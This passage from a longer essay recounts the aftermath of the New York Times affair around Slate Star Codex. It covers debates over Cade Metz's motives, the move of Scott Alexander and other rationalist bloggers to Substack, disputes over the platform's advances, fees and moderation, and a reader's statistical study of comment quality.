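Rationalists had already shown that they could put up with criticism. In July 2020, while Alexander was still offline, the New Yorker published Gideon Lewis-Kraus's long profile of the blog and the quarrel around it, *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (2020). Lewis-Kraus thought that Alexander's supporters had overreacted and read a sinister pattern into an ordinary reporting assignment. De Marco (2020) noted the next day, in *Scooped*, that the blog's readers on Reddit mostly liked the piece. The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on the blog whom Metz later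 quoted in the Times, called it "perceptive, reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*.

Greer considered Lewis-Kraus's profile the best evidence against Metz. He argued that Lewis-Kraus had researched his subject well, so his criticisms were accurate and the people he criticised accepted them with little complaint. Aaronson also preferred the profile to Metz's article, partly because Lewis-Kraus let Alexander speak for a few sentences at a time, which Metz never did.

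The comparison makes the New Yorker look a little better than it should. Lewis-Kraus had more space, and he left out the surname when readers cared most about it. Spiers thought a longer Times article might have captured the blog's depth as well. Metz told Davis that he found the profile unfair to him.

### The question of motive

In January 2021, when he believed the story was dead, Alexander did not think Metz had set out to attack him. Three weeks later he wrote that the Times had misrepresented him "as retaliation" for his protest, though the only evidence he gave was the warning from insiders.

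Spiers thought that only someone inside a very small bubble could believe Alexander's explanation that the article was revenge. She wrote that most people at the Times had never heard of SSC, and that a reporter with six other stories to finish would not spend time planning revenge. In 17 years in journalism, she had seen an editor order a deliberately negative piece only once, and it was a tiny celebrity gossip item. Yglesias called the article terrible, but he too found Alexander's explanation too conspiratorial.

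Spiers is persuasive about how reporters work, but she underrates how much the Times had been thinking about Alexander. His readers had filled an editor's inbox and cancelled subscriptions, and some had posted Metz's address and phone number on Twitter. The political writer Will Wilkinson started from that experience in a long defence of the article, which Newcomer recommended. He argued that any reporter would wonder what a man who deletes his own blog is hiding, and would look for the posts that might upset an employer or a patient. On this account, Metz wrote about Murray and Voldemort because they might explain why Alexander had panicked. Wilkinson admitted that he was speculating. If he was right, the protest did make the article more hostile, as Alexander believed, though for a different reason.

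Greer also rejected the revenge theory, though he thought even less of the article than Spiers did. He wrote that reporters simplify twice, first when they choose what to investigate and again when they fit the results into a small space. A reporter who has little time and expects an internet subculture to be full of extremists will find what he expects. Greer thought the Times made this worse, and quoted a former editor there who remembered reporters scrambling to fit their stories to what people inside the paper called "the narrative". He didn't think this excused Metz, and found it almost worse that a reporter could do such damage without caring much either way.

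Greer's explanation needs the fewest assumptions, but it doesn't explain why the covid story disappeared. Metz had known about that story from the start, so ignorance can't be the reason. Aaronson (2021), in *Archive for February, 2021*, asked what had happened to it and what part the editors had played. He had at first said he would talk to Metz again, but changed his mind two days later. A rationalist who had also spoken to Metz in 2020 was milder, writing under Davis's interview that the article was "lame, but it's not evil".

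Metz's later work gives some support to the milder view. In August 2025 he wrote about Lighthaven, a rationalist meeting place in Berkeley, and referred to the community's "near-religious concerns" about AI. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, Davis (2025) told him that the sentence would have been just as informative without the adjective. Metz replied that ordinary readers need to understand that nobody knows how to get from today's technology to a machine that destroys humanity, and that his job is to explain this in plain language. He was still choosing words that made the rationalists sound odd, even though nobody had deleted a blog or flooded an inbox this time. But he was also still writing about the same people, so a grudge could explain the wording too.

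## Why rationalist writers moved to Substack, and what it changed

Alexander began negotiating with Substack while he still feared that the Times would print his name. In his September 2020 update on Slate Star Codex, he wrote that he would feel safer with several sources of income and in a big group that promises to defend its bloggers. His readers had already complained about Substack's confusing comments, pop-up reminders to subscribe, and paywalls. Alexander said the company had promised to make the comments as much like Slate Star Codex's as possible and to let him turn the reminders off. He would have to charge only for some hidden open threads.

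By the relaunch, he planned to charge for slightly more. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten quoted his idea of putting a few "very impulsive Culture War posts" behind the paywall so that they wouldn't go viral. One replied that people would then believe whoever misquoted him. Several thought $10 a month was too much for a single writer, when $5 was more common.

### The advance

Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Substack had also offered him an advance. When he refused to believe the company's estimate of what he could earn, it offered to pay him a large part of that amount for his first year in exchange for the same share of his subscription income. He would keep the rest, so that readers who wanted to support him would still have a reason to subscribe. After a year he would move to the normal terms or leave.

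Ignoring Substack's usual fee, a writer earns more by taking the advance only if Substack's income forecast was too high. As an invented example, suppose Substack forecasts an income of 100 and pays the writer 80 in exchange for 80% of the actual income. If subscribers pay only 60, the writer gets the 80 plus a fifth of 60, or 92 in total. If they pay 150, the writer gets 110 and would have earned more without the deal. At exactly 100, the two arrangements pay the same.

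Alexander's subscriptions brought in very slightly more than forecast, and he concluded that he had lost money by taking the deal. But a writer without an advance pays Substack 10%, which raises the break-even point in the invented example from 100 to about 114. Unless his figures already allowed for the fee, he probably came out a little ahead.

Matthew Yglesias lost money by taking an advance from Substack. He expected to keep about $380,000 in his first year and estimated that he would have kept $775,000 without the advance. ACX readers understood the advance to be $250,000, which is consistent with his figures. Subscription revenue of about $861,000 would leave $775,000 after Substack's 10% fee, while $250,000 plus 15% of that revenue is roughly $380,000.

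Critics called the advances a scam, arguing that other writers would see people getting rich on Substack and assume that readers were paying them, when the money came from the company. Others suspected Substack of using the payments to choose what kind of writer it attracted. Alexander replied that the company had made its forecasts believable by betting on them, and had gained customers and money as a result. Yglesias confirmed that this had happened in his case, and the journalist Matt Taibbi said that everyone he knew would have earned more without an advance.

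This is a good answer about the writers Alexander mentions, because their readers paid more than Substack had. It is less reassuring for anyone who hoped to copy them. Alexander cautioned that he had arrived with tens of thousands of readers, gathered over ten years, and that most people won't make much money on Substack. Some writers also valued the certainty more than he did. Emily Nunn, who writes a newsletter about salad, told Fortune (2021) that she could not have made as much in a year any other way. In return she had to publish at least twice a week, the condition she found most burdensome.

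### The writers who followed

Ozy Brennan, a long-time effective altruist, moved the blog Thing of Things from WordPress to Substack in 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist known for long posts on covid and AI, was more hesitant. He found WordPress's new editor effectively unusable. When a Substack representative approached him, he published the arguments for and against moving and asked readers what he had missed. Most favoured the move, though one who worked with Ghost, an open-source rival, argued at length for Ghost instead. In *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (December 2023), Mowshowitz called Substack the primary home of his writing, though he still posted full copies on LessWrong.

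Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who is close to the rationalists, became Substack's keenest advocate among them. In *Who Should Switch to Substack?*, published on his blog Bet On It, he said he was in "a proselytizing frame of mind" and had been pressing Robin Hanson, the philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Don Boudreaux to move. He expected 90% of a blog's readers to subscribe to the new version, and many new ones to find it, since Substack lets people follow all their blogs in one place. He had put off his own move because he liked to customise his blog's appearance, a reason he now thought foolish. The only local blog he wouldn't confidently urge to switch was Marginal Revolution, whose readers happily visit it several times a day.

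Hanson eventually moved to Substack too, probably in late 2022 or 2023. Substack was founded in 2017, and a commenter on his announcement described it as more than half a decade old. Hanson gave little reason for the move. He wrote that he was slow to adopt new things, including smartphones, and that he had been blogging on an independent site since 2006. His readers supplied reasons. One had stopped reading Overcoming Bias because he didn't want to check a website every day, and another had gone cross-eyed trying to read it on a phone.

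Writers who joined Substack more recently also mention reaching readers. A neuroscience blogger who left WordPress after 15 years explained in *Migrating to Substack* (2025) that social media sites now show fewer links, so writers need to reach people by email. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, kept his old blog but started a second one on Substack in November 2025. He called it an experiment in finding new audiences in *Crunch Time for Humanity* (2025).

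The shutdown explains Alexander's move to Substack much better than it explains the later writers' moves. He needed protection because of the Times affair, while they mostly wanted readers, and some wanted better software. The affair may still have helped draw them there indirectly, because it sent the community's most popular blogger to Substack, where thousands of his readers opened accounts and entered their card details. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought Substack had paid for star writers in the hope that their audiences would stay and read others. Another doubted that this worked, because they had found every Substack blog they read through links from elsewhere.

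Brennan, who has used Substack for years, gives more cautious advice than Caplan. In *How to succeed on Substack*, Brennan likes being able to reach readers without an editor's permission and to cover subjects that newspapers consider too specialised. But Brennan thinks very few people should try to make a career of it, because the most successful writers there often publish five to seven posts a week. Brennan recommends that everyone else post whenever they have something to say and keep a separate website as well. In Brennan's view, Substack suits news better than posts that people will want in five years, because its archives are a pain to read and Google indexes most of them poorly. A commenter disagreed about Google and said his own Substack had done very well there since 2020.

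### The case for an independent site

Gwern Branwen, a rationalist essayist who runs his own website, called Hanson's move "a bad change" in the comments on the announcement. He accepted that Substack is good at getting people to pay, which he called a killer feature for someone like Alexander, but Hanson presumably didn't intend to charge. He complained that Overcoming Bias had lost its tags, lists of posts by author, sidebar of recent comments and monthly archives. Readers now faced subscription prompts all over the page, a full-screen advertisement, slow loading and comment threads that kept collapsing. Another reader asked what had happened to the comments on Hanson's old debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

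Branwen also objected that Substack was running at a loss on investors' money and would eventually have to get more out of its users. He cited the technology writer Cory Doctorow, who calls this process "enshittification": a service is good for its users until they depend on it, then gets worse as its owners try to make it profitable.

A reader who admired Branwen's work told him that very few people care about such design details and that convenience matters far more. Caplan's gain in readers seemed to prove it. Branwen answered that the gain proved little because Caplan had also changed what he wrote and how. He added that Hanson could have copied his posts to Substack, as Mowshowitz did, without destroying the old site. This seems right, and is close to what Brennan recommends. Readers who didn't bother to visit Hanson's website would still have received his emails, and nobody would have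 lost the archive.

Several writers have stayed independent. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, moved 120 posts from LessWrong to his own site, which he says took more than 2,220 revisions to build (*Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*). Zack M. Davis, who interviewed Metz, gave up on WordPress in 2026 after it failed to publish one of his posts. In *Blogging Technology Interlude*, Davis (2026) describes building a replacement in Python, a language he knows, so that he can change anything he likes. Like Mowshowitz, he left WordPress because the software was poor, but he had the skill to write his own.

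### Censorship and extremists

Some rationalists feared that Substack would end up censoring its writers. One reader told Mowshowitz that nobody blames WordPress for what people publish with it, because WordPress is boring and its blogs all look different. Substack, the reader argued, puts its brand on everything and wants to be famous, which attracts controversy and then pressure, and companies usually give in to pressure eventually. The technology writer John Gruber also objects to the branding. He liked a comparison between writers who talk about "my Substack" and a novelist who tells people to read "my Amazon" (Gruber 2024).

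Alexander, as quoted by his readers on Astral Codex Ten, answered that Substack had resisted such demands so far and that he would leave if he felt too constrained. Caplan thought the company had made a credible promise, because writers can take their list of subscribers' email addresses with them. But a writer commenting on Bet On It warned that Substack won't redirect web addresses ending in substack.com, so a writer who leaves without a separate domain breaks every old link.

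The fiercest complaint about Substack was that it removes too little. In November 2023, the journalist Jonathan Katz reported in The Atlantic finding 16 newsletters with swastikas or similar symbols. According to Platformer's *Why Substack is at a crossroads*, 247 Substack writers then signed an open letter asking the company to explain its policy. Co-founder Hamish McKenzie replied that he didn't like Nazis either, but that censoring them or cutting off their income makes the problem worse. Within weeks, the company had removed five newsletters for inciting violence.

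A critique published by Middlebury, an American college, repeated the Substack author Ken White's point that the company can't claim to oppose censorship in principle because it already bans pornography, hate speech and doxxing. The rule against doxxing matters most to Alexander's story, and Substack's record on it is mixed. Garbage Day's *It's time to leave Substack* says that newsletters on the platform doxxed and harassed transgender writers in 2021, and that Substack still hosted those newsletters and let them earn money. Alexander had joined for protection against outsiders such as the Times, but Substack offered less protection to people harassed by its own writers.

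The argument resumed in 2025 after Substack sent some users a notification promoting a newsletter with a swastika logo. Substack said the notification was an accident. David Farrier, a New Zealand journalist, left that August. He wrote in his newsletter, Webworm, that extremists will always exist online, but that he wouldn't stay with a company whose algorithms promote them. *Hello World (xpost from substack)* (2025), on charity.wtf, recounts how its writer, an engineer, faced the same complaint when she moved from WordPress that December. She stopped work on the move, consulted colleagues, customers and the person behind a site that urges people to leave Substack, and decided to stay.

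### The cost of staying and of leaving

Substack still takes 10% of a newsletter's income, which costs beginners little but becomes expensive as they succeed. White writes in *Thoughts tagged "Substack"* that she pays about $85 a month to run her newsletter on her own copy of Ghost. Substack would cost more than that once a newsletter earned over about $850 a month, and White says she saves hundreds or even thousands of dollars a month.

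Many stay anyway, because leaving takes work and puts income at risk. Gleason (2025) reports in *Some of New Zealand's biggest Substack writers are leaving the platform* that Farrier set aside a week for the move and had worried that leaving would get harder the longer he waited. Bernard Hickey, whose newsletter supports five full-time jobs, was still considering leaving. Gleason reports that the founders were thinking about introducing advertising, roughly as Branwen had predicted.

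Substack remains large despite these departures. It announced five million paid subscriptions in March 2025, and Press Gazette still used that figure in its 2026 ranking. The media analyst Simon Owens found this worrying in *Is Substack's subscription growth slowing down?*, because the company apparently hadn't reached six million, although the previous million had taken only a few months. preipomedia responds in *The Numbers Don't Show a Substack Collapse* that the number of visitors has more than doubled in three years. Both can be right, since visitors don't have to pay. But unease about the company has spread well beyond the rationalists, and in February 2026 Open Legal Blog Archive's *Avoiding the Platform Trap* advised lawyers on where else to publish.

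### What happened to the comments

Substack had promised Alexander comments like the old ones, and many of his readers thought it had broken that promise. On Astral Codex Ten they complained that long threads loaded slowly, especially on phones, and that they lost their place whenever the page reloaded. One former regular of the open threads now ignored them for this reason. Others thought the new site looked better and that people always complain about a redesign.

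An anonymous reader tried to measure the change in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an entry in the blog's annual review contest. The reader collected about 1.8 million comments on 2,460 posts from both blogs. They came from 24,485 people besides Alexander, about 40% of whom had commented only once. The study used four measures of quality:

- Depth of discussion, from the number of earlier comments above each reply and the share of comments that nobody answered.
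- Freedom, from the share of comments containing words on a list of sensitive subjects. The list accidentally counted "transport", because it searched for anything beginning with "trans".
- Politeness, from a neural network trained to recognise abusive comments.
- Complexity, from length, long words, variety of vocabulary and reading age.

Comments per post peaked in April 2016, then dropped to a steady 400 to 600. They fell again, to perhaps 300 to 400, when ACX began in early 2021, and had recovered by 2024. The author found that all four measures changed direction around the move to Substack, and "two-and-a-half" of them around 2016.

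A change in trend doesn't always mean the comments got worse, though. Abuse fell throughout the SSC years and was lowest in 2021, when the blog moved. Discussions were deepest in 2025, although more comments also went unanswered. When the author combined the four measures, 2016 to 2018 were the best years, and 2025 was slightly above average.

Several readers thought the first drop happened simply because Alexander began posting open threads more often. Just after April 2016, he went from one every two weeks to two a week. A commenter who had run a regular series in those threads argued on Astral Codex Ten that this would spread the same conversation over more posts, and that people would abandon each thread sooner, leaving more comments unanswered. The commenter also pointed out that nobody remembered noticing a change in 2016, though everybody had noticed the one in 2021.

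The author replied that the same pattern appears without the open threads, though with more noise. This rules out a simple counting error, but the author conceded that the extra threads may have changed how people commented everywhere on the blog. The author still preferred to blame a combination of the new schedule and Donald Trump, who came up in about 11% of comments in January 2017, but couldn't think of a test that would settle the question.

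It's impossible to tell from the data how much of the second drop was due to Substack, because several things changed at about the same time. Besides the change in software, the blog had gone seven months with hardly any new posts, and some of its most devoted commenters had settled on Data Secrets Lox. David Friedman said he spent more time on another forum because he found the arguments on ACX less interesting. The Times affair brought in new readers, and one commenter suspected that they had come for the culture war and had little interest in long guest posts about land taxes. The study also left out ACX's subscriber-only threads, where some of the keenest readers talk. A blog that moved without first shutting down, such as Hanson's, would make a useful comparison. The recovery suggests that the platform didn't do permanent damage.

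### Alexander's writing and his subscribers

Some readers thought Alexander's writing had got worse, a complaint he addressed in *Why Do I Suck?* (February 2022). In a survey of his readers, most had rated his work about the same as before, but those who saw a difference mostly thought it had declined. He suggested that he had used up ideas saved over many years, that other people now criticised the left well enough without him, and that a large audience made it harder to think aloud.

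Alexander denied that moving to Substack had made his writing worse, reasonably pointing out that most of the people who saw a decline dated it to several years before the move. He also denied that the Times had frightened him into caution, but his only argument was that this didn't match his "internal experience". Earlier in the same post he had argued that praise and abuse shape a writer's style without the writer noticing, so his own impression isn't enough to rule it out. One reader on Astral Codex Ten thought he had become less of a heretic after the newspaper "beat up" on him, while others thought people were comparing his new posts only with the best of the old ones.

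Thousands of people bought subscriptions to Astral Codex Ten in January 2021, but the number then fell by about 10% a year, according to the blog's *2023 Subscription Drive + Free Unlocked Posts*. Scott Alexander still called his income from the blog embarrassingly large. The decline was partly his own choice, because he had asked Substack to remove its pop-ups and previews of paid posts, so few readers thought about subscribing. *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* reports that the numbers had fallen every year since 2022 but seemed to be levelling out. Alexander attributed the early burst of support to the blog's launch and its coverage in the New York Times.
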